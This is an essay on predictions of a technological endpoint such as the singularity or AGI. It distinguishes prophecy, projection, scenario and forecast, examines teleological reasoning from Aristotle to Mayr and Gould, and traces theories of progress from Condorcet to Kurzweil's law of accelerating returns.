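# Teleology and progress narratives in predictions of a technological endpoint, and how they differ from scientific forecasting

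## What a prediction of a technological endpoint claims

In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published an equation in *Science* that predicted the world's population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Actual growth began to fall behind the equation around 1993, partly because birth rates declined, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026).

Predictions about technology often describe history as leading to a state after which past patterns no longer hold. An endpoint is a final or decisive state, good or bad, that somebody predicts technology will reach. Common examples are the technological singularity (a supposed point at which technical change becomes so fast or deep that earlier experience no longer guides prediction), artificial general intelligence, an abundance in which machines make nearly everything cheap, and human extinction. A permanent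 plateau is also an endpoint. Someone who predicts that computers will level off for good just short of human ability is predicting a final state of technology, and needs the same kind of evidence as someone who predicts a take-off.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine able to do most or all of the intellectual work that people do. Definitions vary, and the difference between "most" and "all" matters a good deal. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has said repeatedly that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", as quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). Taken literally, that includes physical work such as plumbing as well as intellectual work such as law. Under a looser definition, AGI could arrive years earlier even if the machines themselves developed in the same way.

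Time horizons avoid some of this trouble because researchers can track them for years without deciding what would count as reaching an endpoint. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI model completes at a given success rate. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Its horizon at 80 percent success is shorter. A reader who concludes from the trend that a one-month horizon is AGI has added an endpoint that isn't part of the measurement.

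### Three meanings of "singularity"

In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about technical progress that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. The wording comes from Ulam's report, not a transcript. The statistician I. J. Good (1964) proposed a possible cause in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, printed the following year. He argued that a machine far better than any person at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) applied the term "singularity" to the creation of intelligence greater than human. Kurzweil predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that the event would occur around 2045, based on long-term trends in computing,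 and he kept that date in *The Singularity is Nearer*.

These writers described different things. Yudkowsky (2007), who writes about the future of AI, sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a stronger claim.

Good belongs to the intelligence explosion school, whose central idea is a feedback loop. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence speeds up the development of more such technology. In the strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and machines become vastly more capable than people before they reach physical limits.

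Vinge's singularity is a limit on how far ahead we can predict. Minds better than ours would make the future stranger than new gadgets alone could, and in the strong version of the claim, nobody can predict anything about that future. The supporting argument is that to predict the moves of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, you would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue. But a spectator who can't predict the computer's next move can still reasonably bet that it will win, so the argument doesn't establish the strong version.

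Yudkowsky places Kurzweil in the accelerating change school, which does not require a superhuman mind to start the acceleration. On this view, technological advances speed up further advances, so people who expect as much change as they have already lived through will expect too little. The strong version adds that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so someone who studies them carefully can predict with fair precision when AI will arrive.

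Yudkowsky objects that people mix the three views together. Their core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. For example, someone might extend Moore's law (the long shrinking of transistors that makes computers more powerful) through the arrival of smarter-than-human AI and on to 2099. Such a prediction is impossible on the strong horizon view, and it is too slow on the strong explosion view, because machines would by then be doing the design work at machine speed. So a chart of computing prices is direct evidence for acceleration, but it is evidence for an explosion only with further premises about how machines would design machines.

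The word's mathematical origin has caused a separate confusion. A function has a singularity where it breaks down, usually because its value approaches infinity, and *Machines of Loving Grace* takes the function here to be the rate of progress. Kurzweil calls the word a metaphor and correctly points out that exponential growth does not imply infinity, since a quantity that doubles every year is still finite in every year. Unlike von Foerster's population curve, Kurzweil's computing curve has no mathematical singularity.

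### One claim in five forms

"Machines will outthink us by 2045" can mean at least five things, depending on how much its author is prepared to stand behind.

| Form | What it is | The 2045 claim in that form |
|---|---|---|
| Prophecy | An unconditional statement that something will happen, with no conditions under which it would not | Machines will outthink us by 2045. |
| Conditional prediction | A statement of what will happen if named conditions hold | If computing keeps getting cheaper at its present rate and no government halts AI research, machines will outthink us by 2045. |
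| Projection | The working out of what follows if a stated trend or assumption continues, with no claim that it will | If machines' scores on a given set of reasoning tests keep rising as they have for ten years, they pass the best human scores before 2045. |
| Scenario | A description of one way events might go, with no claim about how likely it is | In 2041 a laboratory hands its research over to its own machines, and by 2045 no person can follow the work. |
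| Forecast | A probability, or a range with probabilities, for an outcome that can later be checked | There is a 40 percent chance that by the end of 2045 one machine will outscore the best human specialists on named tests in twenty named fields. |

The prediction that machines will outthink humans by the end of 2045 is wrong if they have not done so by then, although the result could still be disputed because the prediction includes no test for "outthink". A conditional prediction is not refuted if its condition fails, which is fair as long as everyone can see whether it failed. "If progress continues" does not meet that standard, because if machines do not outthink humans, the forecaster can always reply that progress did not continue.

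A projection can be wrong only if its data or arithmetic is wrong. A demographer who calculates that California will have 35 million people in 2000 if present rates of birth, death and migration continue is not claiming that they will continue. A planner who builds schools based on that number needs a forecast but is using a projection. Von Foerster and his colleagues discussed this distinction in a 1962 *Science* article, which Stuart Umpleby lists in *Papers on World Population* as "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies".

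Scenarios are the least demanding to write, because their steps need only be possible and consistent with one another. They are also easy to believe too strongly, because adding detail makes a story feel more likely even though it can only lower the probability that the whole story comes true.

A forecaster claims a probability rather than certainty, and is judged on a track record. A single outcome can't refute a forecast of 40 percent, but a long run of such forecasts counts against the forecaster if the events happened far more or far less than 40 percent of the time. Good came close to making a forecast when he wrote, in a passage Vinge quotes, that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not appear within the twentieth century. It didn't, which counts mildly against him, since "more probable than not" allows up to a 50 percent chance that it wouldn't. Vinge was more careful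 about dates. He knew of the complaint that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years, so he wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave no probability for that range, and "surprised" might mean a 5 percent or a 25 percent chance of the event falling outside it.

An author can turn a conditional prediction into a forecast by putting probabilities on the conditions. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that computing keeps getting cheaper and no government halts the research. If both happen, the chance that machines outthink people by 2045 is 80 percent; otherwise it is 10 percent. The forecast is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52, or 52 percent. Someone who hears only "machines will outthink us by 2045" doesn't learn the three probabilities behind the forecast, and so can't tell which to dispute.

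A prediction is a prophecy if its author names no conditions under which it would fail, whether or not it uses equations. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, a report on von Foerster's paper, contrasted his "earnest and scholarly equations" with the shattering revelation of a mystic, but that contrast concerns where a prediction comes from. Von Foerster's paper is a mixed case. Its subtitle makes the date a projection by including a condition (if population grows as it has for two thousand years), but further on he and his colleagues write that they can predict doomsday to within about ten years.

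### Four questions about any endpoint

Whatever form a prediction takes, a reader can ask four things about it:

1. Is there a direction, meaning a sustained change one way in a measured quantity?
2. Is there a mechanism, a cause that would carry the change as far as the endpoint?
3. Would it happen whatever people did?
4. Is the end state good, and is it final?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not justify answering yes to the next. Vinge's essay illustrates this, because he answers all four and needs different evidence for each.

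Vinge based his dates largely on the improvement of computer hardware, which had followed what he called an "amazingly steady curve". But he also described how hardware could fall short. At a workshop in 1992, a minority of participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, in which case the shortfall might be a factor of ten billion. At a hypothetical rate of tenfold improvement every five years, the smaller gap would close in fifteen years and the larger in fifty. Vinge thought that the larger gap might never close, because engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex design work needed to keep improving hardware. Performance would then level off, and nothing would "wake up".

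The forecaster also has to choose which point on a curve counts as the endpoint, as Kurzweil did in his 2005 book when he set the threshold at a billion times the power of all human intelligence today. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reports that he passes over the early 2030s as not yet profound enough and settles on the 2040s, when the computing capacity produced each year would reach that threshold.

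A mechanism has to be strong enough to produce the predicted endpoint. Suppose each improvement in Yudkowsky's chain reaction sets off *r* further improvements on average. With *r* = 0.9, the first improvement leads to 0.9 more, then 0.81, and so on, for a total of 10 including the first. With *r* = 1.1, the series keeps growing until something outside it intervenes, so only in this second case does the feedback loop produce an explosion. One weak loop doesn't rule out an explosion, though, because several loops together may be strong enough. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates AI-driven improvement in software, in chip technology and in chip production, and argues that software and chip technology together might be enough even if software alone proved too weak.

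Predictions also differ on whether people could prevent the endpoint or simply choose not to pursue it. Good believed in the mechanism of an intelligence explosion but doubted that anyone would fund it adequately. He valued an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times the worth to the world of the economist J. M. Keynes, which one estimate had put at £100,000 million or more. Yet he thought it unlikely that anyone would put up more than about a thousandth of one Keynes, some £100 million, and difficult to raise even that without building the machine first. If the explosion depends on funding, it is not inevitable. Vinge, by contrast, argued that the singularity will happen if it can, because every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that banning it merely lets somebody else get there first. He may be right, but this is a claim about rivalry between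 states and between firms, and trends in hardware are not evidence for or against it.

A prediction that the endpoint is certain to arrive does not imply that the result will be good. Vinge argued that the event could not be prevented, and he listed the physical extinction of the human race as a possible result, adding that it might not be the scariest. He also thought that people were free to set the initial conditions, which left the outcome partly open. Good began his paper by saying that human survival depended on building the machine early, but he also wrote that, although the machine's value would be enormous, "the sign is uncertain", because it might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely or make humanity redundant.

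Whether an endpoint is good is also a separate question from whether it is final. I. J. Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Human inventing would then end, but machines would continue to invent. The levelling-off that Vinge imagined would end progress, though the people living in it would probably see it as a golden age. His singularity might kill everyone, but it would also begin a new era.

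## Teleology: explaining by ends, and why a direction is not a goal

Teleology means explaining something by the end it serves or leads to. "Computers have become faster every decade" describes only a direction. "Computers have become faster because machine intelligence is on its way" is teleological because it explains the change by something that has not happened yet. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* (2024) contrasts a causal and a teleological answer to why coronavirus spread around the world. The causal answer is that too many people failed to keep their distance or wear masks, which happened before the spread. The teleological answer is that the virus spread so that it could replicate and survive, which explains the spread by a later event.

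Explaining something by its purpose can be legitimate. A chair exists for sitting on and eyes are for seeing, and few scientists would object to either statement. So a critic can't dismiss a prediction about technology just because its author talks about purposes. Whether the objection holds depends on the role the purpose plays in the explanation.

### Aristotle's final causes and Kant's caution

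Aristotle thought that a full explanation could involve four kinds of cause. For a bronze statue, the material cause is the bronze, the formal cause is the shape, and the efficient cause is the art of bronze-casting. The final cause is the finished statue, for the sake of which the sculptor prepares the mould and pours the metal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* explains that a final cause does not require a mind. Aristotle wanted a model that also applied to the growth of plants and animals, which nobody plans.

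In the *Physics*, Aristotle defended final causes against the view that all of nature works the way rain does. Warm air rises, cools, turns to water and falls. The rain may feed the corn or spoil the harvest, but it doesn't fall for the sake of either. On this view, teeth may likewise just happen to grow sharp at the front and broad at the back, and animals with that arrangement survive while the others die. He replied that coincidence can't explain why teeth regularly grow in the way the animal needs.

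Aristotle's argument was reasonable while coincidence was the best alternative anyone had. Darwin later supplied a better one: animals inherit their teeth from ancestors that survived partly because of their teeth, so the match between teeth and needs is regular even though no future state brings it about. Aristotle had inferred the best explanation he could find, and such an inference is only as strong as the set of alternatives considered. Anyone who concludes from a long, steady trend that technology must have a goal is making the same kind of inference, and has to consider whether earlier causes could explain the trend without one.

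Aristotle also thought that an end must be good. He wrote that "not everything that is last claims to be an end", only what is best. By that standard, human extinction could be the last stage of technology without being its purpose, just as death comes last in a life but is not the purpose of growing up.

Immanuel Kant took a more cautious view in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790). He thought an organism differs from a watch because its parts produce and maintain one another, as when a tree grows leaves and the leaves feed the tree. Kant held that people can't make sense of organisms without treating them as if they had a purpose, but that this only guides inquiry and doesn't show that the purpose is real. Such a guide can still be useful. Robert Boyle reported in 1688 that William Harvey had discovered the circulation of the blood by asking what the valves in the veins were for. The question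 led Harvey to a mechanism that he could test without mentioning purposes. Treating history as if it had a purpose likewise helps a forecaster only if it leads to a mechanism that can be tested in this way.

### When a purpose explains something

In "Functions" (1973), the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. Only the pumping helps explain why animals have hearts, so pumping is the function and the sound is a side effect. *Function and Teleology* applies the same idea to windscreen wipers, which are on the car because the manufacturer wanted something to clear water. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, judged that Wright had "decisively re-oriented" the debate and that much of the later literature had refined his idea, including work by people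 who denied doing so.

*Functional Analysis and Etiology* quotes Robert Cummins's objection that what a heart does is causally irrelevant to its being there. A heart can't pump until it exists, so its own pumping can't explain why it exists. But the pumping of earlier hearts can, because it kept the animal's ancestors alive long enough to have offspring, which inherited the genes for building hearts. The "because" in Wright's formula therefore refers to the past. With the wipers, it refers to what a designer expected them to do, an expectation that came before the wipers existed.

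Wright's formula still counts some effects as functions when they are not. The philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist whose laser uses chlorine gas from a rubber hose. The hose breaks, and the escaping gas knocks the scientist out before he can repair it. The break persists because it releases gas, yet nobody would say that releasing gas is its function. The case would be different if someone had wanted the leak, or if past selection had favored leaky hoses over sound ones.

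Explaining something by its purpose is legitimate if an agent intends that purpose, or if selection has preserved things of its kind because earlier ones had the same effect. The explanation is defective if neither is true and it relies on a later state to cause the earlier ones.

Biologists tried to mark the distinction with a new word. In 1958, Colin Pittendrigh suggested "teleonomic" for end-directed systems, so that biologists could describe them without accepting what he took to be Aristotle's teleology. Hennig quotes the suggestion and adds that the adjective had appeared in a very similar sense about twenty years earlier. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr defined it more strictly in essays that Junger (1993) excerpted in *A Selection of Passages from Ernst Mayr*. He called a process teleonomic if it owes its goal-directedness to a program, such as the genetic program that builds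 an animal from an egg. Mayr distinguished this from teleology in the sense of a purpose behind nature or evolution, for which he thought biologists had found no evidence. He called a process "teleomatic" if it reaches an end state just by following physical laws, as a stone does when it falls down a well.

The vocabulary never caught on widely, and "program" describes a bird's genes more loosely than a computer's instructions. But Mayr's definition suggests a good question about any process that seems to have a goal. What is already in the system that directs it towards that goal?

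### A ball, a thermostat, natural selection and an AI laboratory

A ball released anywhere inside a bowl comes to rest at the bottom. The bottom is an attractor, a state that a system reaches from many starting points through ordinary causes, without any purpose. Gravity, friction and the slope of the bowl fully explain the ball's motion at each moment, so saying that it rolls in order to reach the bottom adds nothing to the explanation.

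Even so, a person can predict where the ball will stop without knowing where it started or which path it will take, so a confident prediction of an end state doesn't require teleology. The forecaster does have to know the shape of the bowl, because the ball may stop in a dent halfway down. Vinge's argument that competition will bring about the singularity is best understood as a claim that technology has an attractor. Supporting that claim requires evidence about how competitors behave, just as predicting where the ball will stop requires measurements of the bowl.

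A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when the room is colder and off when it is warmer, so the heating runs for longer if somebody opens a window. The person who set the thermostat chose the goal. The device looks purposeful because it corrects errors, but Mayr pointed out that feedback only makes the pursuit of a goal more precise. "The heating came on to bring the room to 20 degrees" is a legitimate explanation because both the setting and the designer's intention existed before the room warmed up. One sign that a goal is involved is that the thermostat can fail. If the room stays at 15 degrees, something has gone wrong, whereas a ball stuck in a dent hasn't failed at anything.

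Natural selection makes it true that eyes are for seeing, but not that evolution was trying to produce them. Each small improvement in sight spread because it helped the animals that already had it. Mayr allowed that a bird can act purposefully when it migrates, but he wrote that historical processes "cannot act purposefully."

A laboratory is a harder case because it has a goal. Suppose a firm exists to build AGI and buys a hundred thousand chips. Saying that it bought them to build AGI is a good explanation, because the managers have that goal now and it leads them to spend the money. The explanation would still be good if AGI turned out to be impossible, just as the wish to make gold explains why alchemists bought furnaces. The firm's goal explains what the firm does, but whether it will succeed depends on whether its methods work.

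The goal also doesn't explain what the firm inherited. Engineers developed graphics chips largely to draw video games, and researchers later found them well suited to training neural networks. A useful test from Mayr is to replace "in order to" with "and thereby". "The wood thrush migrates in order to escape the winter" loses something, because escaping the winter is part of why thrushes migrate. "Firms developed graphics chips in order to make modern AI possible" is false, but becomes true with "and thereby made modern AI possible".

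If most large firms and governments adopted AGI as their goal, society would have a shared purpose in an ordinary sense. That purpose would still belong to people, who adopted it at a certain time and could give it up. The United States set itself the goal of landing people on the Moon in 1961, and for eight years that goal explained what hundreds of thousands of people were doing at work, but the country gave up Moon landings after 1972. A forecaster can use a shared goal as evidence by estimating how long people will keep pursuing it and how likely they are to succeed, while someone who says that history itself is heading for AGI makes neither estimate.

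### How a trend can arise without a drive

In *Full House* (1996), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that a long rise doesn't need a push upwards, even a purposeless one. Life began about as simple as life can be, at what Gould called a "left wall", so it had room to become more complex but almost none to become simpler. As life diversified, some lineages became more complex, while bacteria stayed near the wall and remained the most common form of life. On Gould's account, the most complex living things could therefore become more complex over time without evolution favouring complexity, although people often take this trend as evidence that it does.

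Imagine a thousand people standing at a wall. At each step, anyone at the wall moves one pace away from it. Everyone else tosses a coin and moves one pace away from the wall for heads or one pace towards it for tails, so they are equally likely to move either way.

Without the wall, the average position would stay at zero, because steps in opposite directions cancel, but the spread would still grow. A person at position *x* moves to *x* + 1 or *x* − 1 with equal probability, and the average of (*x* + 1)² and (*x* − 1)² is *x*² + 1, so each step adds 1 to the average squared distance. After *n* steps that average is *n*, and the typical distance is about √*n*. The wall replaces each position on the left with its mirror image on the right. The average distance from the wall is then close to √(2*n*/π), or about 0.8 × √*n*, which is 8 paces after 100 steps and 80 after 10,000.

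The distance of the person farthest from the wall is even more misleading. In a group of a thousand, the farthest person will typically be around 34 paces out after 100 steps and around 340 after 10,000, when about two thirds of the group will still be within 100 paces of the wall. A chart of the greatest distance would show a long climb, although no one away from the wall ever tended to move outwards. Different people would also be farthest out at different times, so the chart wouldn't show any one person's path.

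A better test is to follow people who start a long way from the wall. If there is no drive, about as many of them will move towards the wall as away from it. Gould reported that the few studies of this kind had found no tendency towards complexity within lineages, and he noted that parasites often become simpler than their free-living ancestors.

A few studies can easily miss a small drive, however. Suppose the coin comes up heads 51 percent of the time. After 100 steps, people who started far from the wall will have moved outwards by an average of only 2 paces, which is hard to detect against a typical spread of 10. After 10,000 steps, they will have moved an average of 200 paces, twice the typical spread. The effect of a drive grows in proportion to time, while random spread grows only with the square root of time, so a bias too weak to notice early on can eventually account for most of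 the movement.

Gould's argument soon reached people who were thinking about the future of technology. In *Stephen Jay Gould and Progress*, a post to a mailing list, the economist Robin Hanson (1997) wrote that the argument made perfect sense to him and that the starting condition could explain progress. The next day, a reply headed *Re: Stephen Jay Gould and Progress* (1997) expressed doubt, because brain sizes had increased markedly over time. That is a fair objection if brains grew in most of the lineages where they could have grown or shrunk, but growth in only a few would just be more extreme cases within a wider spread. *The "Drunkard's Walk" Theory of Complexity* criticises Gould for the idea that organisms merely "wander" into complexity. Gould accepted that natural selection adapts organisms to their surroundings but denied that it favours complexity on average, and one example of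 a complex organ produced by selection doesn't rebut that claim.

Technology resembles the random walk less closely than life does. Chip designers try to make faster chips and customers pay more for them, so there is a drive, and we have direct evidence of it. Gould's argument doesn't undermine that evidence, but it does mean a chart of the most advanced machine in each decade can't establish a drive by itself. The chart could rise just because people were building a wider variety of machines.

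Gould also claimed that if the history of life were restarted repeatedly, it would produce different complex creatures each time and hardly ever a self-conscious one. Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, disagreed in *Life's Solution* (2003). His main evidence was convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve similar solutions. Octopuses and vertebrates both have eyes that work like cameras, although their last common ancestor had at most a much simpler light-sensitive organ. Bats and dolphins both find their way by echoes. Conway Morris argued that lineages keep evolving the same solutions because only a few work well, and that given enough time, something like human intelligence was very likely to appear.

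If he is right, evolution has attractors. The evidence is good for camera eyes, which evolved several times, and much weaker for an intelligence that builds machines, which has evolved once on Earth. We can also learn little from that one case about how likely such an intelligence was, because we could only ask the question on a planet where it had evolved. In technology, the closest parallel to convergence is simultaneous invention, when several people independently invent the same thing. Neither convergence nor simultaneous invention would mean that evolution or technology has a goal. Dolphins and sharks evolved similar shapes because those shapes reduce drag in water, not because evolution was aiming for them.

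### Progress from a starting point and progress towards a truth

People can also strive to improve something without approaching any final state. Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that science works this way. He suggested replacing "evolution-toward-what-we-wish-to-know" with evolution from what we already know. Scientists adopt a new theory if it solves an important problem that nothing else can and keeps most of the old theory's ability to solve problems. Over time they solve more problems, and more precisely. This is progress from where they began, and Kuhn saw no need to add that it brings them closer to one complete and true account of nature.

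Kuhn compared his proposal to Darwin's. Many of Darwin's readers had already met the idea that humans descended from apes, and Kuhn thought they were disturbed most by the idea that evolution had no goal. Kuhn also explained why science seems to have been heading for its present state all along. The winners of a scientific revolution train the next generation, who no longer read most of the books the losing side relied on. These students learn a history that leads straight to their current beliefs, and they tend to overlook what their field lost on the way.

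Philosophers were hostile at first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* singles out a 1964 review by Dudley Shapere, which stressed the book's relativist implications. If theories don't get closer to the truth, it is hard to explain why their predictions keep improving. Kuhn acknowledged that the world must have special characteristics for science to be possible, and that he couldn't say what they were. He kept the comparison with evolution and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn*, moved towards a fully evolutionary philosophy of science late in his career.

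The history of technology mostly fits Kuhn's description, and the dispute about truth matters less there, because engines aren't true or false. Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. James Watt made steam engines use less coal, and later engineers put them on rails. Each improved on what already existed, and the early builders didn't need to have railways in mind.

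There are exceptions, because physics and mathematics sometimes set a limit in advance. Sadi Carnot showed in 1824 that the two temperatures between which any heat engine runs limit the share of heat it can turn into work. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that a noisy communication channel has a maximum rate at which it can carry data reliably, and modern codes come very close to that rate. In these cases engineers can say how far they are from the limit, so it makes sense to speak of progress towards it.

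We have no theory, comparable to Carnot's or Shannon's, that we could use to calculate how far away AGI is. Human performance is a reference point that people chose, and chess programs kept improving after they passed it. The claim that this year's models can complete longer tasks than last year's therefore requires only a starting point, while the claim that we are 80 percent of the way to AGI requires a scale with a defined endpoint. Someone who predicts a permanent plateau also needs to identify such a limit, or some other cause that would prevent further progress.

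### Experiments on purpose-based thinking

People may also be inclined to see goals where there are none. Kelemen and Rosset (2009), in *Human Function Compunction*, asked adults to judge whether explanations were correct, either fast, moderately fast or without time pressure. Those under pressure accepted more false purpose-based explanations, such as "the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life". They did no worse on control statements such as "hills form because floodwater freezes", which suggests that they weren't just answering carelessly.

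In the first study of *Professional Physical Scientists Display Tenacious Teleological Tendencies*, Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013) used the same approach to compare physical scientists at top-ranked American universities with undergraduates and with members of the public of about the scientists' age. Participants judged the explanations either under time pressure or with no time limit. The scientists accepted fewer false purpose-based explanations overall than the other two groups, but like them accepted more under time pressure while staying accurate on the control statements. In a second study, humanities scholars accepted about as many as the scientists did, which according to The Psychologist was still fewer than college students accepted. A long education therefore seems to reduce the tendency, but training in science doesn't seem to reduce it further.

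Kelemen and her colleagues concluded that people explain things by purpose unless they have learned not to, and that education only partly suppresses the habit. The results fit that view, but they have another possible explanation. Warmth does nurture life, so a hurried reader might accept the sentence about the sun because its two halves are true and related, without noticing what "because" implies. Freezing floodwater has no such connection with hills. The American results also can't establish that the habit is universal. Rottman (2017) points out that a universal bias should also be detectable in China, where the philosophical and religious traditions are very different.

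The finding also does not mean that experts reason this way when they have time to think. *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology* cites it but warns against assuming that expert reasoning about evolution inherently favours unsupported stories about purpose. People in these experiments judged statements about nature within seconds, which is a poor guide to how somebody writes a long forecast about technology.

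*Students' "teleological misconceptions" in evolution education* (2020) describes an experiment in which seven- and eight-year-olds chose between two reasons why plants and emeralds are green. Most preferred a purpose for plants ("it helps there be more of them") and a physical explanation for emeralds ("they consist of tiny green parts"). The paper argues that students' mistake about evolution is to assume design, not to explain things by their purpose. Assuming design may be especially tempting with technology, because each machine in a series of inventions had a designer, even though nobody designed the series.

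## Progress as a law of history, from Condorcet to Kurzweil

A theory of progress usually combines five claims: things accumulate, they get better, the improvement reaches every part of life, it was inevitable, and it will either continue forever or one day be complete. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the rest. Libraries hold more books than they did in 1700, but that isn't evidence of whether people have become kinder, and even a general improvement over three centuries might have been luck.

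The historian J. B. Bury combined most of these claims into one definition in *The Idea of Progress* (1920). In his definition, believers in progress think that people have slowly advanced in a definite and desirable direction and will continue to do so indefinitely. The advance must also come from human nature. If it depended on an outside power's will, nobody could count on it continuing, and the idea would revert to a belief in Providence. Bury thought that nobody could prove such a theory true or false. He may be right about the theory as a whole, but anyone can test parts of it separately, for example by counting books or measuring lifespans.

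### What the classical writers claimed

Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot, later a French finance minister, lectured on the progress of the human mind at the Sorbonne in 1750. The mathematician Condorcet wrote his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* while hiding from the Jacobins, and it appeared in 1795, the year after he died in prison. Auguste Comte set out his law of three stages in the *Course in Positive Philosophy* (1830–42). Herbert Spencer published "Progress: Its Law and Cause" in 1857, and Karl Marx summarised his theory of history in an 1859 preface. All five had theories of progress, but these differed more than the shared term suggests.

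| Writer | What accumulates | Does life improve? | Everywhere? | Necessarily? | Endless or completed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turgot | Knowledge, which writing preserves | Yes, slowly and with setbacks | No, the fine arts reach a limit | Nearly, since even wars and ambition help it along | Endless for knowledge |
| Condorcet | Knowledge and better methods | Yes | Yes, including morals, equality and lifespan | Yes, barring a physical catastrophe | No known limit |
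| Comte | Scientific knowledge | Yes | Yes, though some sciences mature late | Yes | Completed in the third stage |
| Marx | Productive power | Eventually | Not while one class exploits another | Yes in 1867, with reservations by 1877 | Class conflict ends and history goes on |
| Spencer | Variety and complexity | Yes | Yes, from the solar system to societies | Yes | An equilibrium, then dissolution |

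Turgot judged the limits of progress separately for each field. He said that knowledge of nature has no limit but that arts that exist to please us are as limited as we are, and he thought the poets of Augustus's Rome had already reached that limit. He may have been wrong about poetry, but asking where the limit is in each field is still a sensible way to begin a forecast.

Condorcet divided history into ten epochs and placed the tenth in the future. He argued that if people can predict events whose laws they know, they should be able to sketch humanity's future from its past. He expected progress to continue as long as the Earth kept its place in the solar system and escaped any general disaster. But he also wrote that no human power could now stop progress, so nothing people did could prove him wrong. He was more careful about lifespan, which he expected to keep rising, though he didn't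 know whether it would approach a fixed limit or eventually pass any limit one could name. Life expectancy in France was then around thirty and is now above eighty. This is good evidence for the direction he predicted but weaker evidence for a law, since much of the gain came from vaccines, sewers and antibiotics that people might have developed much later.

According to Comte, people in every branch of knowledge first explain events through gods, then through abstract essences, and finally reach a "fixed and definitive" stage in which they look only for regularities they can observe. People who believe in such an endpoint can easily be wrong about what lies beyond it. In 1835 Comte wrote that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars. About twenty-five years later, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen identified elements in the Sun's atmosphere from its light.

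Marx proposed a mechanism in which productive power grows until property relations hold it back, and the resulting conflict ends in revolution. He expected capitalism to be the last system built on such a conflict. Its end would close the "prehistory" of human society, so the endpoint he predicted was also a beginning. In the preface to *Capital* (1867) he wrote of tendencies that work with iron necessity, but in a letter of about 1877 he objected to a critic who had turned his account of western Europe into a path that every people must follow.

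Spencer complained that the usual idea of progress was teleological because it counted only changes that made people happier. He asked what the change itself consisted of, and answered that everything moves from the uniform to the varied because each cause has more than one effect. He ended by calling progress a "beneficent necessity". His mechanism might explain why variety grows, but it doesn't show that this growth is beneficial, since new kinds of fraud also make an economy more varied.

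Bury divided theories of progress into those whose proponents described a final state and thought it was close, and those that left the end unknown and remote. He placed Comte in the first group. He also warned against an "illusion of finality" and applied that warning to the doctrine of progress itself.

### Kurzweil's law, step by step

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns has an endless part, which is a feedback loop, and a completed part. In a short statement for Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he wrote that the "returns" of an evolutionary process, such as its speed or cost-effectiveness, increase exponentially because each generation of tools helps to make the next. In a second, financial loop, people put more resources into computing as it becomes more cost-effective.

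*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the mathematical appendix to Kurzweil's book, expresses his argument in equations. Let *V* be the speed of computation and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Speed is proportional to knowledge, so *V* = *aW*. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to speed, so d*W*/d*t* = *bV*. Substituting gives d*W*/d*t* = *abW*, so *W* grows exponentially. If the resources that people devote to computing also grow exponentially, the growth rate itself keeps rising, and the result is a double exponential.

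Kurzweil calls the assumption that *V* = *aW* conservative, since independent innovations multiply one another's effects. The assumption about how knowledge grows is more doubtful. If each advance becomes harder to find in proportion to what people already know, then d*W*/d*t* = *bV*/*W* = *ab*, a constant, and knowledge grows linearly despite the feedback loop. So the loop doesn't imply exponential growth, and only measurements can show how strong it is. The growth in resources can't continue indefinitely either, because computing can't take up more than the whole economy.

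The best measurements are of price-performance, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. STVP's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2024) describes the chart, which covers mechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes, discrete components and integrated circuits. Each point shows a machine with leading price-performance for its time. On a logarithmic scale, the points form a nearly straight line with a slight upward bend, which Kurzweil interprets as double-exponential growth. Gould's warning about charts of extremes matters less here, because buyers who want cheap computing care about the leaders.

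Kurzweil (2006) was confident about such series and distinguished them from things that are hard to predict. He said that if asked for the cost of a unit of computing in 2010, or of sequencing a base pair of DNA in 2012, he could give a figure that was likely to be correct. The law is supposed to cover more than computing, however, and the *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* objects that he leaves out the many technologies that have violated it. Airliners, for instance, cruise at about the speed they did in the 1960s.

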